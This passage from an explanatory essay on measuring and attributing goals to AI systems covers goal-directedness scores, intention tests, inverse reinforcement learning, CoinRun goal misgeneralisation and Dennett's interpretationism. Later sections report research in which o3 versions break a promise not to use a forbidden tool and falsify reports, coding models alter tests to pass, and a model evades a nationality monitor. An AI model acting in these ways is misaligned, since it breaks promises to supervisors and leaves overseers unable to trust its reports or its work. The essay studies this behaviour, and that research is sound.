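By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and his co-authors count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For networks trained by reward, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished network usually isn't an agent, since nothing changes it any more. Language-model agents are less clear-cut, because one that reads in an error message that a command no longer works may try another without retraining.

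The method can also expose mistakes in safety arguments. Researchers had proposed rewarding content recommenders for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than real clicks, to stop them from manipulating people's opinions. Kenton and his co-authors asked what would happen if people's opinions responded differently to recommendations. If developers had built the user model from past clicks, as they commonly do, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their test, the recommender still influences people in a goal-directed way.

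### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The third test gives a score instead of a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much it helps to predict a system's actions if we suppose that it is pursuing a particular goal. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), requires the system's policy or a record of its behaviour, a utility function to test, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment.

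A goal alone doesn't predict how often a system will make mistakes. MacDermott and his co-authors therefore consider every level of success that a system with the goal could have. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to build in any further assumptions ("entropy" is a measure of randomness). When there is only one decision to make, these policies all have the form

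π_β(*a*) = exp(β·*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·*u*(*b*))

where *u*(*a*) is the utility expected from action *a* and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. For a series of decisions, *u* also has to include what the system can expect to gain later, which an algorithm calculates by working backwards from the last step.

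The score compares the best of these predictions with guessing:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, *U* is the utility function, *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the decisions. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 90% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best-fitting β is ln 3, or about 1.10, because it makes the model predict the right direction with probability 0.9. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.693, which is 0.37 nats lower.

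A mouse that chose at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. A mouse that went to the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.19, so the score falls much faster than the success rate. The robot with two doors scores the same as a mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time. On the robot's 20 changed trials, the aim model saved 10.6 bits compared with guessing, which is 0.53 bits or 0.37 nats per trial.

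A mouse that went *away* from the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since avoiding cheese so consistently is no more likely to be an accident than finding it, though they note that one could add a minus sign for such cases. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because half the β then gives the same predictions. The maximum score increases with the number of decisions and options. Ten two-way choices allow up to 6.9 nats, so a raw score of 3 means little unless we know the task.

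Often nobody knows which goal to test. In the unknown-goal version, a researcher specifies a class of utility functions and takes the highest score that any of them achieves. Or she can specify only the variables the system might care about. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, the only possibilities are that the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent. For larger problems, the researchers represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck before it finds the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

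They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square towards the cliff. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured an agent that always acted optimally.

| Size of goal | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
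| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the known goal mostly fell as the goal became easier, because more policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score for the unknown goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one did. In the first row, the search found no utility function that predicted as well as the real one, which illustrates the lower bound.

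In another experiment, the agent took some of its actions at random. When 10% were random, it scored 2.4 for the real goal and 26.1 for the best-scoring goal the search found. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that acted well nine times in ten. One likely reason is that MEG compares the agent with a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while this agent's random moves were as likely to take it towards the cliff as in any other direction.

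### Telling intended effects from side effects

A system that pursues one goal brings about many other outcomes along the way. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for which of these outcomes the system intended. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome of its action if an alternative it rejected would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed either way.

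In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payout at 100 and the garage at 40, so burning it gains him 60 and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If he were sure to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him more than burning it (100 rather than 60), so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, so the car's destruction was a side effect. This test resembles the earlier question of whether a bomber would still fly if the civilians had left.

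The complete definition also covers agents with several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative as good, with nothing in the set that isn't needed. This excludes the newsletter that the charity also sends her, but includes steps towards a goal. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive.

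This definition requires knowing what the system believes and values, so the researchers add a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it acts differently once someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that acts optimally under every possible change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

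The behavioural version has been applied to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. Earlier researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of this agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

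Ward and his co-authors also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model's answer was to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the answer was to take the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model intended the user to get emergency help.

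In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, which is hard to believe. The researchers suggest that it may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or that the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Adding words to a prompt to guarantee an outcome may also change what the model recognises and which goals it acts on. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, develops a measure of intention for single episodes that also compares what happened with altered versions of events.

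### Variables, candidate goals and cost

For all these tests, someone must first decide what to measure. If the diagram for Kenton's test leaves out the variable an agent cares about, the algorithm labels that variable's causes as the goal. If it leaves out the real decision, the algorithm labels the decision's effects as decisions. MacDermott and his co-authors add that researchers can draw the same mouse with or without separate variables for how the ice and the cheese behave, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when those variables are included. Their own score can also be misleadingly low if nobody measured what the system was pursuing, and it can change when a researcher replaces "got cheese or not" with a finer scale.

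If the candidate goals are too broad, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum MEG score, because one of those goals is to perform exactly those actions. This is like the observer who said that the robot wanted whatever was behind the door it chose. For the same reason, it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. MacDermott's group avoids the problem by scoring goals that concern the results of actions, not the actions themselves. Another remedy is to penalise complicated goals, as Orseau's weights can do. A test that looks at internal states can also be too easy to pass. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats a machine's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and under its definition even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting.

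Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask which goal a score refers to. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Telling any two of these apart would take a new experiment, and someone can always describe the goal more finely. They also imagine a grid with no cheese, where every path serves the goal equally well and wandering at random looks the same as searching. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero here, but they argue that this doesn't show the mouse lacks the goal, because zero is also the highest score possible in that grid.

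MacDermott's group describes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure of evidence, and a grid without cheese provides none. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their first conclusion seems too strong. People choose the variables and the candidate goals, but how well those choices work is an objective fact, as Dennett said of the intentional stance. Even then, several goals may predict past behaviour equally well.

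MEG is also limited because it measures how well a goal predicts a system in the situations the system usually encounters, so a spurious goal can score as well as the true one if the two always go together. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott's group suggests recalculating the score after changing the environment, which would make MEG a changed-case test like Kenton's, but left this for later work.

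The amount of computation these tests need grows quickly. Kenton's method requires a great many experiments, and MEG has to work out what a goal-seeker would do throughout the environment, which may be impossible for large environments. The calculations are harder still with several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

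### Language models

A system can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If its towers would average 15 cm with random choices and 18 cm with full use of its abilities, and they actually average 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A weak model that fully uses its abilities can score 1 even though its towers are short.

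To find out what a model could do, the researchers first tested each part of the task separately. In one test, the model only had to estimate a block's height, and it could take unlimited measurements with a tool that had random errors of about 10%. The researchers then used these results in simulations to predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it worked as carefully on each part as it had in the separate tests.

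The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking is out of date, but the method is still usable.

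A low score doesn't show that a model lacks aims. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops after one measurement could be pursuing those aims effectively. The method also assumes that a model understands how the parts of the task fit together, and that it tries at least as hard on the small tests as on the large ones.

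*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. It uses both because repeated failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, and a system with harmful goals might behave well while that serves those goals. However, probes don't settle which goal to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that someone who reads a goal from a network's internal states still has to distinguish it from a slightly more specific one, just as someone watching the mouse does.

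## Why past behaviour leaves aims undetermined

Several sets of beliefs and aims can fit the same observed behaviour equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. For example, a hospital robot carries samples from a ward to the laboratory. It has always gone through the yard, which takes five minutes, although the main hall would take two. One nurse thinks the robot wants to arrive quickly and believes the hall is usually blocked. Another thinks it knows the hall is clear but wants to keep away from people. Both explanations fit every trip the robot has made so far.

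### Belief, desire and action

The nurses can both be right about the past because an aim predicts an action only in combination with beliefs. Suppose a blocked hall would cost the robot ten extra minutes. Let *p* be the probability it gives to a blockage, and *c* the number of minutes it would spend to avoid the people in the hall. It prefers the yard whenever 2 + 10*p* + *c* is more than 5, which is the same as

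10*p* + *c* > 3

The first nurse's explanation might be *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0, and the second's *p* = 0 and *c* = 4. A mixture such as *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 2 also satisfies the inequality. The nurses would learn nothing new from another thousand trips through the yard, because those trips would satisfy the same inequality.

If an engineer reads the robot's map and finds that it puts the chance of a blockage at 0.1, *c* must be more than 2. If she instead knows that the robot has no preference about people, *p* must be more than 0.3. Knowing the action and either the belief or the desire therefore narrows down the other without giving its exact value, whereas knowing both the belief and the desire is enough to work out the action.

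*General agents contain world models* (2025) describes how an artificial agent's policy, goal and world model are related, with the world model taking the place of beliefs. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. The paper shows how to derive the world model from a policy and a goal, and proves that agents need more accurate world models to achieve more complex goals.

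The nurses' explanations lead to different predictions if someone installs a sensor that shows the robot the hall is clear. If the robot trusts the sensor, *p* falls to 0, so the first nurse has to predict that it will take the hall and the second that it will stay in the yard. One of them will be wrong, even though both had always predicted correctly before.

### Working backwards to a goal

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning represent a goal by a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible. This set is large and always includes the function that gives everything a reward of zero, because then no policy is better than any other. They suggested choosing a function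 that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb gives a definite answer, but the machine's real goal may differ from the function it picks.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If we double every reward or add the same amount to all of them, the agent's choices stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the broader point that how much ambiguity we can tolerate depends on what we want the reward function for. If we only want to compute the best policy, any function with the same best policies as the true one will do. As long as nothing changes in the hospital, either nurse's explanation is good enough for planning deliveries.

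More varied observations can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour doesn't identify its reward function. They show that, for agents that act with a certain amount of randomness, it helps to watch the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors, which set how much less later rewards count. This is a mathematical argument for changed-case tests, but it relies on knowing how the agent turns its goal into actions.

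### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, don't assume that the agent is rational. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. If we know nothing about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can suppose a planner that would produce that behaviour whatever the reward was. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because we can suppose a planner that fits its behaviour there too.

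The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any agent at all:

- It wants nothing, and its planner simply carries out the behaviour we observed.
- Its only desire at each moment is to do exactly what it does, and it always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
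- It wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and it always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three explanations need hardly any code beyond a description of the behaviour itself, so they are among the shortest in any reasonable programming language. A sensible explanation of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify human biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim that sensible explanations are longer a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

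Simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. We could describe a chess program as wanting to win and choosing the moves most likely to achieve that, or as wanting to lose and choosing the moves least likely to achieve that. Both descriptions predict the same move in every position, and the second is only a couple of minus signs longer. Similarly, reversing a utility function leaves MacDermott's goal-directedness score unchanged.

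Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share some of them. Dennett's method of intentional prediction uses two, that a system is rational until shown otherwise and that it has the desires it ought to have. These work well for people, whose needs we know. They are much less secure for a trained network, because we are often still trying to find out what training has led it to want.

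The observer in this argument knows the agent's whole policy, so she can predict everything it will do, but she can't tell which of its actions are mistakes. That matters if she wants to help the agent achieve its aims, or to know what it would do if it planned better. Most people who deal with machines have the opposite difficulty. They may know a machine's aims but still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation.

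### How much behaviour reveals about the next choice

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far observations of a machine in one environment limit what it might do in another. Their main results rest on four assumptions:

1. The machine behaves as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, which represents what affects what.
2. In the environment where observers watched it, this model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision. Bellot and his co-authors call such a machine "grounded".
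3. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
4. The observers can measure this utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and have data on the results of every decision.

In the example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery, which has a utility of 1, also depends on whether the patient's blood pressure is in a certain range. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is.

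| Type | Blood pressure in range | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

Treatment B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Suppose a hospital now uses it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure into the range. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment with their blood pressure in the range, so the AI could believe almost anything about them. In one causal model that fits all the data, B would now cure 80% and A only 20%. In another that fits equally well, B would cure 40% and A 80%. The AI would have behaved identically with either model until now, but with the first it will keep prescribing B and with the second it will switch to A.

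To find out whether we can rule out A, we compare the worst result the AI could expect from B with the best it could expect from A. At worst, B cures only the 40% of patients whom we have seen recover with their blood pressure in the range. At best, A cures the 20% whom we have seen recover in the range, plus all the 60% whose blood pressure was outside it. If Δ is the AI's expected utility from B minus its expected utility from A, the lowest possible value is

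min Δ = P_B(in range, recovers) − [P_A(in range, recovers) + 1 − P_A(in range)]

= 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

Here P_B and P_A are the proportions of patients observed under each treatment. If this number were positive, the AI would certainly not prescribe A. The same calculation with the treatments swapped gives −0.8, so we can't rule out B either.

The calculation is more useful when the new situation was already common in the old data. Suppose that 90% of the original patients had blood pressure in the range, and that 80% of all patients were in the range and recovered with B, compared with 50% for A. B's advantage over A in the new situation is then at least 0.8 − (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.2, so the AI won't prescribe A, whatever it believes about the other 10% of patients.

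When we know exactly what has changed, as with the second drug, this bound is tight. If it doesn't rule out a treatment, some causal model that fits all the data would lead the AI to choose that treatment, so no other analysis of the same data could rule it out. But if we know only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, and not how, the lowest possible value is −1 for every pair of decisions, and we can't infer anything from the data about what the AI will choose.

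Knowing a little about the new situation can help. If we know that 90% of the new patients have blood pressure in the range, compared with 40% of the old ones, the lower limits become −0.55 and −1. The formula for this case isn't tight, so these limits may understate how predictable the AI is.

Even the tightest possible bound can also be too wide to be useful. Bellot and colleagues asked whether an AI's behaviour could reveal if it believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have had the same outcome had they belonged to another group. If people in the first group have an average outcome of 0.6, the difference the AI expects could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. No better limits are possible, but the interval always contains zero and is always one unit wide. The AI's behaviour therefore can't show that it believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly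 fair.

The first three assumptions describe an unusually competent machine, and relaxing them makes prediction harder. If the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55 for one treatment and from −0.8 to −0.88 for the other.

The fourth assumption takes for granted what an attribution of aims is supposed to establish. The AI may instead be pursuing a substitute that accompanied recovery during training. If we know the substitute is present in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the two are related, both limits are −1.

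### The coin and the end of the level

The video game CoinRun, in which an agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect, shows how a substitute for the intended aim can go unnoticed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on many different automatically generated levels, full of enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "it wants the coin", "it wants to go right" and "it wants to reach the wall" all predicted the same successful behaviour.

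Once the researchers moved the coin to random places, only the last two explanations still fitted the agent's behaviour, though it avoided obstacles as competently as before. To distinguish between them, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent whose aim was to reach the wall should have stayed there or come back. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

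The agent had one part that chose actions and another that learned to estimate how much reward was still to come. This estimate was highest when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone inferring the agent's aim from these estimates would have concluded that it was to reach the wall, whereas someone watching its movements would more likely have concluded that it was to move right.

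In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was even partly after the coin. The researchers think its small advantage comes from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also watched it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

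They then used their own algorithm to produce two candidate goals from the training data and some unscored images of the new levels. One corresponded to getting the coin and the other to going right. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, and that choice supplied one bit of information. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The original agent had trained for 200 million steps without receiving that bit, because the coin had always been at the end of the level.

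Developers can also separate the two aims in training. In Langosco's experiments, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. But developers have to think of the rival aim before they can make such a change. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They could not have learned from its training record whether it had learned to seek yellow things or lines.

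### What graders want and what users want

For a language model, the aims corresponding to the coin and the wall might be satisfying the user and getting a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. Either aim would produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated these aims by changing what models believed.

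The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that treated it as a fact that the grader prefers one style of code. The documents described what people or graders preferred, but never how an AI behaved, so that a model couldn't imitate behaviour it had read about. The researchers didn't state the preference in the model's instructions because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise the 

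situation as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

In preliminary experiments, the documents gave only one party's preference, and the results were ambiguous for the same reason the hospital robot's route was. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style, it may adopt that style to please the grader, or because it infers that users like it too. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that a fictional EU law required a particular way of building lists in code. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

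The researchers solved this by teaching each copy of a model that the grader and users prefer different code. One copy learned that the grader prefers this way of building lists and that users prefer an ordinary loop. The other learned the reverse. If the copies write different code, and each follows what it learned the grader prefers, an attempt to please users can no longer explain their behaviour.

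The team first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think they hadn't trained this version strongly enough. Their documents may also have made the grader's preferences more persuasive, so comparisons between models that read the same documents are more reliable than any single result.

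They then compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which rewarded capability and included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

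| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had been trying to do what the leadership wanted, it should have broken more promises in the second column than in the first. Its 9% would have looked reassuring in an ordinary honesty test, although the same model usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded this. A second experiment, on falsifying reports, had a similar result. On questions of coding style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the other parties' relative influence changed much less.

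Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by altering the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks. In one comparison of coding styles, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

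These experiments don't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and his co-authors deliberately count both as reward-seeking, and either would produce the results in the table. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out what the model does when the grader can no longer affect the outcomes the model cares about. The results also may not describe the original models, because the training on invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

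### Dennett's reply, and what a safety analyst needs

If several interpretations remain possible after every experiment, perhaps there is no single correct one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued this about translation. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his view that a sentence always has alternative translations and that nothing objective in the world decides which is right.

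Dennett similarly thought that two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could both be good even if they differed substantially and predicted different actions. He thought there might then be no deeper fact that made one of them true, just as Jones and Brown both made money from their patterns although they disagreed about what was pattern and what was noise. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted the view that having a belief is like having a virus, a matter of internal fact, with what he called interpretationism, the view that it is more like having style or talent.

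If two interpretations of a machine's aims agree about everything it would do in any situation, a safety analyst loses no predictions by choosing the more convenient one. She has no reason, for example, to investigate whether a chess program wants to win or wants to lose but chooses its moves badly.

An analyst can't accept Dennett's reply as a reason to stop testing. The reply applies to interpretations that remain equally good after all the evidence is in, and an analyst rarely has more than a small part of the evidence. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted the agent's behaviour equally well until somebody moved the coin. Even before that, there was a fact about what the agent would do if the coin were moved, and Dennett's reply doesn't deny this.

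*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case where it matters in practice whether a model has a plan or just a habit. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get information about nationality past the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people.

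Anyone testing a detector for strategic deception must first label this example as deceptive or not. Smith and colleagues argue that such labels require claims about a model's beliefs and goals that are difficult to establish at best, and may be underdetermined for current language models. They recommend changing what the model believes and observing how its behaviour changes. In the loan case, an analyst could convince the model that nobody was monitoring the summaries. If the model had been hiding the applicants' nationality, it could now mention nationality openly, whereas a habit of harsh writing would probably continue.

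Two interpretations with equally good records overall may still differ in how useful they are to an analyst. Suppose each correctly predicts 99% of an agent's actions, but only one predicts that the agent will delete its logs when it believes nobody is watching. Until the analyst can test that case, she should prevent the agent from deleting its logs, even though she doesn't know which interpretation is true.

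Past behaviour also doesn't settle what a machine will do once its developers change it. Two descriptions of its aims may both fit everything the current version does but lead to different predictions about the next version, because the same behaviour is a mistake under one description and a goal under the other. A coding agent that often leaves tests unrun may be trying to check its work and doing so badly, or it may be trying to finish quickly. If developers made it better at achieving its goals, it would check its work more thoroughly in the first case and take faster shortcuts in the second.

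## Whether predictive success is enough for having aims

Suppose that attributing an aim to a machine predicts its behaviour better than any rival model does, in both familiar and changed conditions. The machine then has that aim in a minimal sense, because it adjusts its behaviour to bring about an outcome, as even a thermostat does. Philosophers disagree about whether it also wants that outcome and has beliefs about how to achieve it.

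Dennett thought that it does. His argument in *True Believers* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We can reliably predict some systems by attributing beliefs and desires to them.
2. No rival description captures the same pattern in their behaviour better.
3. To have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that shows this pattern.
4. Therefore, these systems have beliefs and desires.

Premise 3 is interpretationism. In Dennett's version, to believe something is simply to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He admitted that this sounds perverse and that his arguments for it had won few converts. But he thought anyone who tried to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we only treat as having them would either never finish or have to settle the matter by decree.

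The main alternative is representationalism, which holds that a belief or desire is an internal state that has content and causes behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a 2011 estimate that most philosophers of mind accept some form of it. If two robots would behave identically in every possible situation, an interpretationist has to say that they have the same beliefs and desires, while a representationalist can say that only one of them has any.

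### Believers who make mistakes

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected to the assumption of rationality behind premise 1. In his example, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter from a customer and gives back 11 cents. A rational agent who knew the price and recognised the coin would have given back 13. Believing that 25 minus 12 is 11 wouldn't make the boy rational, because a rational agent would have noticed that this conflicts with the rest of his arithmetic. Yet the boy obviously has beliefs and just got his sum wrong. Stich argued that if only perfectly rational systems have beliefs, people have none, and that if the standard is lower, we can no longer work out what someone believes by asking what they ought to believe.

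Dennett agreed that nobody is perfectly rational. He claimed only that predicting people by treating them as rational works well, not perfectly. Where it fails, he thought there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes, just as nobody can draw the correct wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. This is plausible for a slip that never recurs, but less plausible if a boy makes the same subtraction mistake every day, because we can then predict his next mistake from how he subtracts, though not from what he ought to believe.

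Some mistakes by language models raise the same problem. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash, or when they stressed that the surgeon was a man.

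It would be odd to say that these models believed a dead woman was about to operate. But people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although Noah built the ark. Nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible. Grzankowski and his co-authors argue that a failure shows that an ability is missing only if its absence is the best explanation for the failure. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry", for example, may fail because it receives the word in chunks rather than as individual letters.

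Stich's objection therefore limits Premise 1 but doesn't refute it. We can predict much of what a system does by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and still learn nothing about its errors.

### Rivals that explain everything

Chemistry is more general and more precise than talk of wants, so Bennett asked why we shouldn't always explain an animal's movements by chemistry instead of by its wants. His requirement that wants should unite otherwise unrelated episodes suggests that someone who knew all the chemistry could still miss what the animal's many ways of getting food have in common. This is a better answer than that we often don't know the chemistry. If that were the only reason to explain movements by wants, premise 2 would merely describe our ignorance, and the animal would lose its desires once we had learned enough.

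Critics often offer a rival explanation of what a language model does, which is that it is just predicting the next fragment of text, or just multiplying matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a rival explanation undermines an attribution of aims only if it is both incompatible with the attribution and better. We can explain what people do by the firing of their neurons, but that doesn't show that they act without reasons. Predicting text can also involve reasoning. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to produce the conclusion of an argument.

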